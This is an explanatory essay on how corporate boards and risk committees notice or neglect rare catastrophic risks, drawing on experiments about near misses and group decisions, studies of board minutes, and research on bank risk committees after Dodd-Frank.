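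Some people keep taking a risk even when they can see the odds. In *The day after the disaster*, Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022) analysed seven experiments in which 841 students chose where to live in a simulated world for 400 rounds. A panel on the screen always showed how often disasters struck, how many houses they hit and how much they cost. In half of the rounds, the two risky villages paid 25% less on average than the safe one, yet students chose a risky village 48% of the time. Some went back repeatedly after suffering disasters. That looks more like accepting the risk than failing to notice it, although they were risking only part of a bonus worth about $2.50.

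### What five quiet years can tell a committee

In the experiments that Wulff and colleagues pooled, people made a median of 20 draws, and in 36% of trials they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. A safety committee that has met every quarter for five years also has 20 observations, but it is looking for something much rarer. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has only about a 0.25% chance each quarter, so the committee will usually see none in that time.

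The committee can compare how likely its record would be under two different levels of risk. If the yearly chance is 1%, the probability of five quiet years is

0.99⁵ = 95.1%.

If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the probability is

0.999⁵ = 99.5%.

The second figure divided by the first is 1.05, so the quiet record is only 1.05 times as likely if the plant is ten times safer. A committee that first thought the two levels equally likely should now put the odds at about 51 to 49 in favour of the safer one.

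A committee would need about 254 years without a disaster for the evidence to favour a yearly risk of 0.1% over one of 1% by ten to one. It could get almost as much evidence from five quiet years at each of 50 plants, but only if the plants were alike and a failure at one did not make failures at the others more likely. A disaster would be much more informative than a quiet spell, because at least one disaster in five years is 9.8 times as likely at a yearly risk of 1% as at 0.1%.

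### Reading a lucky escape as a success

Near misses, in which luck prevents a disaster, happen more often than disasters and could give a committee more to learn from, but people may take them as reassurance. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower after a failure.

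In later experiments, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about a near miss made riskier choices than people who did not. Those who knew felt safer, but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure. A director might therefore give the same probability of failure as last year and still worry less about it.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, similarly found that people who had come through a near miss with a storm or flood took fewer precautions against the next threat. According to the research news service Newswise, this was true of professional risk experts as well as the general public.

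Near misses can also make people more cautious. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) distinguished disasters that did not happen from disasters that almost happened. People tend to feel safe if a storm turns away and leaves no damage, but they are more likely to think about what could have happened to them if it drops a tree on the neighbour's car. Liang and colleagues found that students became slightly more cautious after a disaster hit neighbouring houses but missed their own, and much more cautious after a direct hit. The students could see the damaged houses on the map, which may be why these near misses did not reassure them.

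A near miss can be good news about a plant's defences if a backup system worked as designed. It is also evidence about how often the plant gets into trouble. Suppose every plant has 30 years with a near miss for each year with a disaster. A plant with a 1% yearly chance of disaster then has a 30% yearly chance of a near miss, and a plant with a 0.1% chance of disaster has a 3% chance of a near miss.

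| Record over five years | Probability at the 1% plant | Probability at the 0.1% plant | What the record favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 95.1% | 99.5% | The lower risk, by 1.05 to 1 |
| At least one disaster | 4.9% | 0.5% | The higher risk, by 9.8 to 1 |
| No year with a near miss | 16.8% | 85.9% | The lower risk, by 5.1 to 1 |
| Two years with near misses | 30.9% | 0.8% | The higher risk, by 38 to 1 |

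The 30-to-1 ratio is invented, and the calculation works only if staff report near misses reliably. If they do, a committee can learn far more from five years of near-miss reports than from five years without a disaster. Directors who count two near misses as two successes would misread the most informative record in the table.

### Describing the same risk over a longer period

If a flood has a 1% chance each year, the chance of at least one flood in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Researchers call using a longer period "broad bracketing". They tested it in six online experiments with almost 10,000 participants, who repeatedly chose whether to pay a small sum to avoid a 1% chance of a much larger loss. One in every hundred participants played for real money, and in most of the experiments they started with $95.

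In the first experiment, participants could pay 45 cents or take a 1% chance of losing $45. Those who saw the chance of a loss over 30 rounds were 11.7 percentage points more likely to pay than those who saw the chance for one round. When the researchers presented the choice as flood insurance, the difference was 15.2 points. It fell to 5.7 points among people from flood-prone American counties, where even among participants who saw only the yearly figure, 72% bought the insurance.

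Describing the risk as a 5% chance over five years raised purchases by 14.1 points, and describing it as an 87% chance over 200 years raised them by 16.8. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the five-year figure and the longer ones. A committee could therefore describe a risk over a period that matches its own planning and still get most of the effect.

The effect usually lasted through 15 rounds in which participants learned each time whether a loss had occurred. The main exception was in the flood-prone counties, where it disappeared in the round immediately after a flood. Although the longer period made people more cautious at first, in the first experiment the share who paid fell by about one percentage point per quiet round, whichever figure they had seen.

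Greater caution was not always a better decision. In most of the experiments, the insurance cost exactly the average loss it covered, so neither buying nor refusing it was a mistake. When the researchers raised the price to almost three times the average loss, fewer people bought it, but the 30-year figure still increased purchases by about as much as before. Someone who wants a board to spend money on safety could quote the chance over a long period, while an opponent could quote the daily chance. Showing the yearly and 30-year figures together seemed to have an intermediate effect, though the evidence for this was weaker.

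These results complicate the distinction between inattention and acceptance. The participants had noticed the risk and had answered questions showing that they understood the choice. Many would still have accepted the risk under one description and paid to avoid it under another that implied the same odds. A board's decision to accept a risk may be just as sensitive to the wording of its papers.

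### When each member knows something different

A board can also miss a danger because each member knows only some of the relevant facts. One director may have heard that a backup pump failed its test, another that inspectors postponed their visit, and a third that the engineer who understood the system has left. Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile experiments, in which a group can find the best option only by combining facts that its members know separately.

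In the original experiment, published in 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus found that 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when members had different information. Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 such studies in 2012 and confirmed that groups often fail to share what only one member knows. Members tend to arrive with a preference, and in discussion they favour facts that support what most of them already prefer.

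Most of these studies used students, but Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, ran the experiment with 141 paid board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, three-quarters of whom sat on supervisory boards. Groups of three had to choose a manager from three candidates. Candidate B had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while A and C each had four strengths and six weaknesses. Each participant saw all of B's weaknesses but only three of B's strengths. For A and C, each participant saw all the strengths but only two of each one's weaknesses. B therefore looked worst to everyone until the group members pooled their information.

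Only eight of the 42 groups that reached a decision (19%) chose B, compared with the 33% expected from picking a name at random. The task was easy for anyone who had all the facts, since all eight board members who saw the full profiles in a trial run chose B. Of the 35 groups where at least two members started with the same preference, 29 chose that candidate. Members were generally confident in their decision, and groups that chose correctly were not significantly more confident than the rest.

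Structured discussion did not help. Coffeng and colleagues gave some groups a form for listing each candidate's strengths and weaknesses, and assigned each member of other groups a candidate to represent. Three of the 21 groups that used either procedure chose B, compared with five of the 21 that used neither. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Members who used a procedure spent longer discussing and were more likely to think they had weighed the arguments well. A board could make the same mistake if it treated a longer debate as proof of a better decision.

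The experiment was harder than a normal board meeting in some ways. The researchers collected the information sheets before the discussion, so members had to rely on memory, and nobody told them that their colleagues had different facts. Groups also had at most 15 minutes to decide. But the task was easier in one way, because members knew that one candidate was objectively best, whereas a safety committee may not know that its members hold pieces of a warning.

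### How far the results carry to directors

Professional experience does not seem to remove these biases. NASA staff misread near misses much as students did, risk experts took fewer precautions after a lucky escape, and Dutch board members did about as badly as students at combining their information. There is less evidence that directors underweight rare events they learn about from experience, because most of those experiments used students or online volunteers playing for small sums.

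Directors also have to answer for their decisions, which could make them more careful. In three later experiments, MBA students and NASA managers and contractors examined near misses more critically after reading messages from the organisation that stressed accountability, the importance of the project or the need to avoid risk. But where a company holds its directors to account mainly for quarterly results, accountability might draw their attention away from rare risks, as the economic models of pay and effort predict.

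A board usually receives more varied information than participants in a laboratory. In one meeting, directors may hear a forecast from an engineer, read about an accident at a competitor and remember their own company's uneventful record. *The Future of Decisions From Experience* (Olschewski et al., 2023) suggests that the laboratory tasks became so simple because researchers mainly wanted to compare them with described gambles. Directors may also not ask for the odds. In one experiment on risky managerial decisions, only 22% of participants looked for information about probabilities. When the researchers gave another group precise probabilities, fewer than 20% mentioned the word "probability" while thinking aloud.

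Meeting repeatedly could help directors learn which colleague to ask about which danger. But Coffeng and colleagues cite earlier research linking familiarity among group members to less information sharing, so a board that has worked together for years may be no better than a new one at finding what only one director knows.

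## What board minutes and board papers show

Few outsiders see a board at work, so researchers have often relied on counts such as the number of meetings a year. In American companies that number correlates with performance, but *Board meetings dynamics and information diffusion* points out that it is unclear whether the extra meetings were used to monitor managers or to educate non-executive directors. Interviews reveal more, but directors may misremember or flatter themselves. Minutes and board packs date from around the time of the meeting and cover the dull items as well as the memorable ones.

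Four groups have analysed board minutes and papers on a large scale, from state-linked companies in Israel, banks in India, small American banks that failed, and large financial companies in Australia. None was looking specifically for catastrophic risks. Their work mostly shows how much attention ordinary business leaves for other subjects.

### How the researchers read the documents

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's 2013 study of Israeli boards used minutes from eleven companies, although the NBER's summary gives the number as nine. Each company supplied one year of minutes from between 2007 and 2009, covering 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings in total. According to the NBER working paper, the minutes were unredacted and included what every participant said. Schwartz-Ziv sorted 2,459 items into 23 topics by hand. For each item, she noted whether directors asked for more information,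 changed the proposal or voted against the chief executive. She reviewed all the coding at least twice, but no second person coded the same minutes, so another reader might have classified some items differently.

*Board conduct in banks* (Agarwal, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) examined minutes from 29 Indian banks. The minutes came from a committee that India's central bank had set up to review bank governance (Indian School of Business, *Blind Spots and Bailouts*, 2024). In February 2014 the committee asked 41 banks for the minutes of their most recent board meetings, so the study is a snapshot of 2013, not a record of the whole year. The researchers sorted each item into one of five categories: risk, business strategy, financial reporting, regulation and compliance, or human resources. They counted an item as deliberated if directors asked for more information, discussed it at length, or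 changed or rejected the proposal.

*Inside the Boardroom* (Bennett, Puri and Soto, 2024) uses a much larger collection of 3,822 sets of minutes from 32 American community banks that failed between 2009 and 2013. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation collected the banks' files soon after they failed. About half a million documents contained the word "minutes", so the researchers trained software on 33,000 hand-labelled examples to find the actual minutes. They then measured attention by counting words, using "capital", for example, to track discussion of the bank's cushion against losses.

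Australia's financial markets regulator, ASIC, had the power to demand the documents it wanted. For its 2019 *Director and officer oversight of non-financial risk report*, it obtained more than 29,000 documents from seven large financial companies and interviewed 60 directors and executives. Non-financial risk meant failed systems and processes, breaches of the law, and staff misconduct. The review followed a public inquiry that had exposed serious misconduct in the industry, so ASIC had reason to expect problems.

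None of these coding schemes has a separate category for slow-building, rare risks. The Israeli companies came from a group of 34 that included the national electricity company, the railways and several ports, yet the 23 topics include neither risk nor safety. A discussion of a possible explosion could have gone under audit, regulation or a business project. In the Indian study, a risk item could be about anything from bad loans to a computer failure.

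### What reaches the agenda

About two-thirds of the items before the Israeli boards and their committees were supervisory, a category that covered audits, accounts, contracts, staff pay, legal matters and formalities. The remaining third, such as budgets, investments, projects and executive appointments, were closer to running the business. Checking how managers handle a hazard is also supervision, so a large supervisory share does not in itself mean that directors neglected danger.

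Only 15 of the 2,459 items, less than 1%, concerned strategy. Directors chose someone to chair the meeting 38 times and approved the minutes of earlier meetings 191 times. One board spent parts of two meetings working out which employees should get a company car and what kind, and then wrote a new policy. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach classed this as a major initiative because the directors had examined the question thoroughly and reached their own answer. Company cars are easy to discuss because every director understands the issue and the board can settle it.

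The average Indian bank board meeting had 50 agenda items, compared with 8.5 at the Israeli companies. Regulation and compliance made up 41% of the Indian boards' items, business strategy 31% and risk 10%. Directors deliberated on only 20% of all the items.

These averages imply that a typical Indian bank board had five risk items in front of it:

50 × 10% = 5.

If directors deliberated on risk as often as on everything else, they gave proper discussion to one of the five:

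5 × 20% = 1.

Even an average of one risk item discussed at length per meeting may be too high an estimate, because the Indian School of Business reports that directors explored risk in depth less often than strategy or regulation. If each of the five items independently had a 20% chance of being discussed at length, directors would discuss none of them at length in about a third of meetings (0.8⁵ = 33%). When they did discuss one, it would probably be a current problem, such as a large borrower in trouble, rather than a disaster that has never happened.

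### How often directors do more than listen

Directors can only choose among the options they are given, and in Israel managers gave boards a single option in 99% of cases. Boards disagreed with the chief executive, wholly or in part, 2.5% of the time.

Two cases from the Israeli minutes illustrate those percentages. At one company that had lost a major strategic partner, the chief executive kept the board informed about the search for a new one, but told the directors of the choice only after making it. The board's only decision was to approve the legal papers two meetings later. At another company, outside and inside experts disagreed about assumptions that would greatly affect the accounts, and the directors had to choose between two versions. They refused and told the experts to agree among themselves. They took a side only after several months, when they had no alternative. Directors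 sometimes ask for options, but they usually want to know which one management prefers.

Low rates of formal disagreement can hide real arguments. Two Israeli boards each thought their chief executive's budget needed large cuts. One board insisted on a new budget, which counts as disagreement in the data. The other approved the original after its chief executive replied that interference came close to a vote of no confidence, and that case does not count as disagreement.

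Broader measures of engagement give higher figures, and they are surprisingly similar across countries.

| Meetings | What counted as engagement | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli boards and committees | Asking for information, changing or shaping a proposal, or not fully backing the chief executive | 19% |
| Indian bank boards | Asking for information, long discussion, or changing or rejecting a proposal | 20% |
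| Indian bank risk committees | The same | 28% |
| Australian risk committees, items for decision | Asking questions, or requesting information, action or changes | 29% |
| Australian risk committees, other items | The same | 32% |

The definitions differ too much for a strict ranking. In Australia a recorded question could be enough, whereas an Israeli director had to ask for further information or do something about the proposal. Many items, such as approving last month's minutes, need no discussion. But leaving out such formalities raises the Israeli figure only to about 22%, so trivial items don't fully explain the low rate.

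Directors seem to have more opportunity to probe in committees than in full board meetings. After controlling for attendance and directors' backgrounds, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that the odds of a request for information were roughly 70% lower in a full board meeting than in a committee. The Indian figures show a similar pattern. This fits the usual argument for delegating work to committees, but the difference may also arise because committees receive items that raise more questions.

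Directors cannot question what they do not hear about. At one Israeli company, the operating figures became so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them to the board. The directors eased the chief executive out, but only after many months. That board could at least notice that the figures had stopped, whereas a board may never have received any figures on a slow-building, rare risk.

### Twenty hours a year for all of a company's risks

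Risk committees are short of time too. In India they met only a third as often as the board. They spent more of their time receiving updates and reports than ratifying decisions, and only 25% of their items were forward-looking. If directors were as likely to deliberate on those items as on others, about 7% of a risk committee's items were both forward-looking and properly discussed.

ASIC found that the risk committees of the seven Australian companies met for between about 10 and 37 hours a year in 2017 and 2018, with an average of 20. Some companies dealt with urgent problems at extra board meetings instead, but ASIC still considered the committees' hours modest for companies of that size and complexity.

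A committee that sat for 20 hours a year over eight meetings would have two and a half hours per meeting. The Australian committees received an average of 10 to 43 papers per meeting, depending on the company. In two and a half hours, directors could spend 15 minutes on each of 10 papers, but only about three and a half minutes on each of 43. One 15-minute item a year on a rare catastrophe would take up just over 1% of the committee's 20 hours.

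Meeting hours leave out preparation. Committee chairs estimated that they needed between five and twelve days a month for their work as chair and as a director, many times longer than the committee sat. Risk committee chairs interviewed elsewhere also described a good deal of work between meetings. But a director who worries about a danger between meetings has to raise it with somebody before anything changes, and the meeting is where the committee can collectively demand action.

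Committees that met about once a month discussed a wider range of new matters than those that met less often, whose agendas varied less from one meeting to the next. Agendas generally consisted mostly of standard and repeated items, and the companies largely fixed them at the start of the year. This resembles March and Simon's prediction that routine work drives out open-ended work. However, the sample included only seven companies, and the causation could be reversed, because a committee may meet more often when more is going wrong.

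### Finding the danger in the board pack

Simon's warning about too much information applies to the Australian board packs. The average pack for a risk committee meeting had 293 pages, and one company's averaged 703. At two minutes a page, a director would need almost ten hours to read the average pack and more than 23 to read that company's average pack. One chair said directors had recently received 900 pages for a round of board and committee meetings, and thought 130 would have been enough.

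Most companies also gave directors a headline report from the chief risk officer, which was supposed to pick out the main dangers. The average length of these reports ranged from 4 to 42 pages across companies. One report used fixed headings and mostly described the risks rated green, or acceptable, before those that had crossed a limit. Others left important information in an appendix or referred readers to further papers without making the connection clear.

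ASIC's reviewers preferred one company's report, which listed risks from most to least severe. The chair of the company's committee said this order was deliberate, because important information had previously been in the papers but nobody had drawn attention to it. ASIC did not recommend a fixed page limit, and a short report can still leave out the most important fact.

Numbers were also scarcer for risks that are hard to measure. One company tracked financial risks with 88 measures and non-financial risks with 14. It broke the financial figures down by country, product and subsidiary, but usually gave only a company-wide total for non-financial risks. Such a total can stay steady while one site gets much worse. ASIC suggested that financial companies learn from industries such as mining, where safety managers track near misses as well as accidents.

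Committee minutes often took months to reach the rest of the board, so the committee's chair gave a spoken update in the meantime, usually in a very short slot. Six of the seven companies also held closed sessions, in which non-executive directors met without managers or with only the chief risk officer. Directors valued these sessions because they could speak freely. Two companies took no minutes of them, and two minuted only some sessions or parts of sessions. Even where minutes existed, ASIC's staff could not tell from them whether the directors had discussed anything serious or agreed to act on it.

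One response was to invite every non-executive director to risk committee meetings. One of the seven companies did this routinely in 2016, and six did by 2019. This way, nothing gets lost between the committee and the board. But some directors complained that so many voices prevented detailed discussion, and that managers presented more favourable news to a larger audience.

### Noticing a breach and living with it

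The Australian papers are most useful for telling whether a board overlooked a risk or accepted it, because the boards had written down in advance how much risk they would tolerate. Managers ran their companies outside those limits for months or years at a time, which ASIC said happened with the board's "tacit acceptance".

A board that sees the same breach on every quarterly report for two years has had eight chances to act. If it neither orders a return to the limit nor raises the limit, it probably does not regard the limit as binding. This is closer to accepting the risk than to overlooking it, although no one has recorded a reason for accepting it. However, several measures in some reports gave a misleading picture of the company's exposure, so directors may have seen a red mark without understanding what it meant.

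The board's conduct at one meeting is harder to excuse. Managers asked the directors to ratify three actions they had taken without the required prior approval. According to the minutes, the board "expressed concern" about each action, but it ratified all three. The directors had plainly noticed the individual failures, but according to ASIC they did not take charge of the wider problem, and the managers who had bypassed the board appeared to shape the internal review of what had gone wrong. More agenda time would have helped little unless the directors had also been willing to refuse ratification.

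Some boards went further. One required the responsible executives to attend and explain every red-rated incident, and held them accountable for resolving it. ASIC did not measure whether that company had fewer serious incidents afterwards.

### When attention turns to a growing problem

The American minutes cover several years at each bank, so they can show when directors began discussing a problem. Bennett and colleagues compared the three years before failure with the period from ten to three years before. In the earlier period, words about meeting procedure made up almost 5% of the minutes, and words about lending made up about 3%. The word "capital" made up 0.22%, or about eight uses in minutes of average length.

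Its frequency began to climb sharply only about two years before failure. Words about bank examiners and regulation rose gradually from around five or six years before. In the final three years, use of the word "risk" was nearly 27% higher than before, and talk of bad loans was up by about 17%. Lending and formalities took up a smaller share.

Directors may have worried about the examiners long before they worried about running out of capital. An outside body with the power to ask questions may have led the board to discuss the bank's problems sooner than it would have on its own. But examiners may simply have visited more often or demanded more written replies. Two years is also not necessarily late. Four years before failure, the banks' equity still averaged about 10% of their assets, so there was no obvious shortage of capital to discuss. The danger at that stage was in the loans, and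 the directors were already discussing lending often. Word counts cannot show whether they were asking if the loans were safe or how to make more of them.

The study's largest gap is the lack of minutes from banks that survived. All 32 banks in the study failed between 2009 and 2013, so for many of them the last two or three years overlapped with an industry-wide financial crisis. Directors of sound banks may have started talking about capital at the same time, in which case the late increase does little to explain why the 32 failed. The finding would be far more important if surviving boards had raised the subject two years earlier.

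Word counts are also a crude measure. "We have ample capital" and "we are running out of capital" count the same. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that directors can discuss solvency at length while rarely using the word. To capture tone, they used software to classify each sentence as positive, negative or neutral. The tone turned clearly negative about three years before failure, roughly a year before the surge in talk of capital.

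Meeting times suggest that the boards mostly shifted their attention rather than adding to it. As failure approached, regular meetings fell from about 13 a year to 11, while special meetings rose from two to three. Regular meetings still lasted about two hours and twenty minutes, and special ones an hour and forty minutes, so total meeting time fell from roughly 34 hours a year to 31. These totals are approximate, but they don't suggest that directors met for longer because their bank was in danger. Attendance rose from 67% to 74%, but independent directors, who had almost never left in normal times, began leaving at a rate of about one every three years at each bank.

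Directors who look into a problem only after seeing a bad figure, as the managers in Simon's 1954 study did, will probably be late to notice a rare risk that builds slowly. A bank that lowers its lending standards may report several years of rising profit before the bad loans appear. Its directors might relax while the danger grows and start asking questions only once the losses arrive. The same could happen at a factory that improves its results by postponing maintenance.

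### Is a tenth of the agenda too little?

Agarwal and colleagues interpret the 41% share for compliance and the 10% share for risk as signs that bank boards give too much attention to compliance and too little to risk. They support this with a model in which directors divide their effort among several tasks and heavy regulation pulls them towards compliance. Their reasoning, which is similar to Holmstrom and Milgrom's, is plausible, but the minutes alone cannot establish it.

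The share of agenda items about risk can differ widely from the share of time the board spends on it. Suppose a five-hour meeting has 50 items, five of them about risk and 20 about compliance. Risk is 10% of the items, however long each one takes. If every item takes six minutes, risk also gets 10% of the time, or half an hour. If the compliance items take two minutes each and the 25 items on other subjects still take six, 110 minutes are left for risk, or 37%. If directors merely note the risk papers at a minute each, risk gets less than 2%.

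The categories also overlap. A report on whether a bank meets its capital requirement might count as compliance, but the requirement exists to stop the bank from failing. A strategic decision to stop lending to property developers could do more for the bank's safety than ten papers from the risk department. Some compliance items are also compulsory, so the board cannot replace them with a discussion it would find more useful.

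Even perfect records of how boards spend their time would not show whether another hour on risk was worth more than the routine business it would replace. A board that spends 10% of its time on risk might be spending too much if the bank is simple and its risk committee does the work well, while 30% might be too little at a bank that depends on overnight funding.

According to the Indian School of Business, the share of items about risk was unrelated to how risky the bank already was. A board that weighed the value of its time would normally spend more of it on risk when the bank was riskier, so the lack of a relationship suggests habit or a standard agenda. This is weak evidence, though, because directors of a risky bank might know about the risk and accept it.

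Second, banks whose boards devoted a larger share of items to risk earned higher returns and had fewer bad loans. Discussing risk may have helped. But boards with few bad loans to deal with may have had more time for general discussion, or good directors may have both run better banks and put risk on the agenda. Returns in an ordinary year also cannot show whether the board was protecting the bank from a catastrophe.

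Agarwal and colleagues are more careful in a summary of the work, writing that they show only evidence "supporting the concern" that compliance may be drawing attention away from strategy and risk. That fairly describes what the minutes can support. The deliberation rate is more worrying than the 10% share, because five more risk papers would achieve little if directors noted those without discussion too.

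### Minutes written with lawyers in mind

Company secretaries know that a regulator or a court may read the minutes, and shareholders do use them in lawsuits. Minutes can therefore understate or overstate the attention a board gave to a risk. One lawyer may advise leaving out a frank discussion of a danger because it could prove that the board knew about it, while another may advise recording every question to prove that the directors were diligent.

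Agarwal and colleagues note that legal experts scrutinise the minutes of American companies, and that the Indian minutes are much more detailed. The failed American banks produced about 3,600 words of minutes for an average meeting in normal times. People speaking at 150 words a minute would say 21,000 words in two hours and twenty minutes, so the minutes hold perhaps a sixth of what people could have said, and someone chose what to include.

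The choice of what to record can also change over time. As the banks approached failure, their minutes grew by almost 30%, to about 4,600 words, although meetings lasted no longer than before. Directors may have talked faster or wasted less time, but it is at least as likely that the minute-takers recorded more because everyone could see that regulators would read the minutes. Bennett and colleagues divided their counts by total word count, which corrects for length but not for a change in what people thought worth recording.

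ASIC had the same difficulty with the Australian minutes, which its staff found brief and formulaic. They warned readers to interpret the 29% and 32% rates of active oversight with that in mind. Minute-taking improved during 2018, while the public inquiry was under way. The minutes also contained more challenges on non-financial risk than on financial risk, and ASIC suggested several possible reasons, including a conscious decision to record them. In Canada, where the regulator expects minutes to contain evidence of challenge, companies now document it more rigorously. ASIC thought this would probably encourage real challenge too, but a count of recorded questions would rise even if it didn't. A company that codes its own minutes to check its agenda would have the same problem once its directors knew what it was counting.

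Minutes probably cover the most serious matters least. When an urgent risk came up between meetings at the Australian companies, sometimes the chief risk officer spoke to the committee's chair, who then telephoned the other members, and sometimes the chief executive went straight to the chair of the board. Directors also talked over dinner and in closed sessions. A researcher who counts agenda items would miss these conversations and might conclude that the board had ignored its biggest problem.

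Board packs are less affected by selective memory than minutes are, because managers write them before the meeting. Reading packs and minutes together gives better evidence than reading either alone. If a danger appears in neither, the directors may still have discussed it privately. If it was on the first page of the pack for several meetings, and the minutes record detailed questions about everything else but none about it, it is much less likely that the secretary simply left the discussion out.

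## Whether risk committees and risk officers make a difference

Minutes show how directors spend their time, but not whether a different arrangement would have prevented any losses. Banks offer better evidence because their share prices and figures on bad loans are public, and because before 2010 some American banks had chosen to have a risk committee while others had not. The United States then required most large banks to have one.

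### A law that forced banks to create committees

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, after the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. The act required every publicly traded bank holding company (a company that owns one or more banks) with at least $10 billion of assets to have a board risk committee. Those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) lists the main conditions. The risk committee had to be separate from other committees, have an independent chair and meet at least once a quarter. All its members had to understand risk management, and at least one had to be an expert. The chief risk officer had to report to both the chief executive and the committee. Banks had until 2015 to comply, and in 2018 Congress raised the threshold for committees to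 $50 billion.

Congress's requirement that banks have risk committees rested on a plausible idea with little research behind it. In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2022) knew of no scientific evidence from the time that forcing banks to create a risk committee would help their owners or the financial system.

The law created a natural experiment because it made some banks add a risk committee that others already had. Only 20% of large banks had one in 2003, but more than 45% had one from 2007 onwards, before any law required it. Researchers can compare how risk changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences.

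Suppose the typical daily swing in share prices fell from 3% to 2% at banks that had to create a committee, and from 3.5% to 2.5% at banks that already had one. Both groups improved by one percentage point, so the estimated effect of the new committees is zero. If the banks with new committees had improved by 1.5 points, the estimated effect would be the extra half point. These estimates are valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

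*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024) reported no evidence that risk committees or risk officers had a causal effect on bank risk. It used data from 2005 to 2018 and five measures of risk: the volatility of daily share returns, tail risk (the average loss on the worst 5% of days), the expected frequency of default, the use of derivatives, and bad loans. In *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the researchers give the results of 120 versions of the analysis. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them and significantly higher in 14%, and there was no significant effect in the other 83%.

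If the mandate had no effect and each of the 120 versions was tested at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about three significant results showing lower risk and three showing higher risk. The actual numbers were about four and 17. The versions overlap too much to count as separate experiments, but they provide almost no evidence that the mandate made banks safer and weak evidence that it made them riskier.

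The researchers also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, using banks with $3 billion to $17 billion of assets. Too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold to make the same comparison for chief risk officers. The evidence is therefore stronger for committees than for officers, and stronger for medium-sized banks than for the largest banks, whose failure would do the most damage.

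In their 2019 draft, Balasubramanyan and colleagues did find strong evidence that risk fell after the act became law. The new committees don't seem to explain that fall, which may be due to the rest of the act or the end of the crisis.

### Why some boards had already chosen a committee

A risk committee can do its job well without reducing risk. An audit committee checks figures that accountants produce under established rules, and those figures may be enough for a bank that mostly makes loans. A bank that trades derivatives also needs forward-looking estimates, such as the most it could expect to lose at a given level of confidence. No standard rules govern how banks produce these estimates, and checking them takes time and specialist knowledge. Stulz and colleagues argue that a board working for shareholders would create a risk committee when this checking became too much for a full board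 meeting. Directors who trusted the estimates might then let managers take more risk if they thought the profit justified it.

The team's revised version of the study, published in 2026, covers 2003 to 2018. As their theory predicted, banks with a committee in 2006 tended to be large and complex and to have less capital to absorb losses. The team also looked for signs that powerful chief executives had prevented banks from having committees. Boards with more directors who had joined after the chief executive took office were less likely to have a committee, but only in one of the five statistical models.

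Of the 61 banks in the sample with more than $10 billion of assets in 2006, 24 had a risk committee. These banks did no better in the crisis than the others, after adjusting for differences such as size and capital. The team then compared banks before and after they created a committee, treating every committee created before 2010 as voluntary and every later one as forced.

| Large banks | What went with having a committee, or a more expert one |
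|---|---|
| Committee in place in 2006, results for 2007 and 2008 | No clear difference in volatility, tail risk, bad loans or share returns; lower return on assets |
| Committee created before 2010 | Lower tail risk, but higher volatility, lower return on equity and lower share returns |
| Created before 2010, more risk expertise | Fewer bad loans and a higher return for the risk taken |
| Committee created in 2010 or later | No clear change in any measure |
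| Created in 2010 or later, more risk expertise | Higher loan losses, but higher returns on assets and equity |

Tail risk can fall even as volatility rises. Suppose one bank's shares move up or down by 2% every day, while another's move by 1% on most days but fall by 5% on one day in 20. The first bank's shares are more volatile (2% against about 1.5%), but their average loss on the worst days is 2% rather than 5%. A voluntary committee might similarly accept more everyday risk while limiting the worst losses.

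That reading fits the purpose of a risk committee, but the evidence for it is limited. The before-and-after comparison must exclude banks that already had a committee when they entered the sample, so the results for voluntary committees come from banks that created one during a few years around the crisis. A bank that voluntarily creates a committee may be replacing its managers or selling risky assets at the same time. In their earlier 2022 draft, Stulz and colleagues reported finding no evidence of lower risk at banks with a committee.

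Going from no experts to experts in half the committee's seats was associated with a fall in bad loans equal to 0.25% of the bank's assets, about half the 2006 average of 0.5% at banks with committees. However, the team defined expertise generously, counting members who had served on another company's risk committee, worked elsewhere as a finance chief or treasurer, or earned an MBA. Expertise probably didn't lower bad loans by itself, because loan losses were higher at banks whose forced committees had more experts. A board that wants a committee may be more likely to listen to the experts on it.

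### What committee chairs say about their work

In 2017 one of the researchers interviewed the chairs of 19 risk committees at American financial companies, 14 of them at banks. The interviews lasted 132 minutes on average. One chair said the audit committee looks in the rear-view mirror while the risk committee watches the road ahead.

The chairs estimated, though, that their committees spent about half their meeting time on regulatory matters (mean 53.7%, median 50%). It is unclear from the published study whether those figures cover all 19 chairs or only the 14 at banks. At the mean share, a committee that met for 20 hours a year, the average at the Australian companies whose papers ASIC examined, would have a little over nine hours for everything else.

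Chairs described discussing the last inspection, preparing for the next one, and working on stress tests, in which a bank estimates its losses in a severe downturn. A stress test is a way of thinking about a rare event, but working out how to answer an inspector's letter is closer to crowding out that kind of thinking.

The researchers also gave the 14 bank transcripts to two language models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked them set questions about each one. On average, the models classified 82% of the chairs who gave a clear answer as saying that regulatory tasks were time-consuming. The models disagreed about whether committees had enough time for new or developing issues. Among the transcripts where each model found clear evidence, GPT-5 Mini answered yes for 38% and Gemini for 75%. Neither figure is precise, because with 14 transcripts at most, changing one answer moves the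 percentage by at least seven points. The researchers themselves judged that the regulatory burden varied a great deal and was heaviest at banks subject to stress tests.

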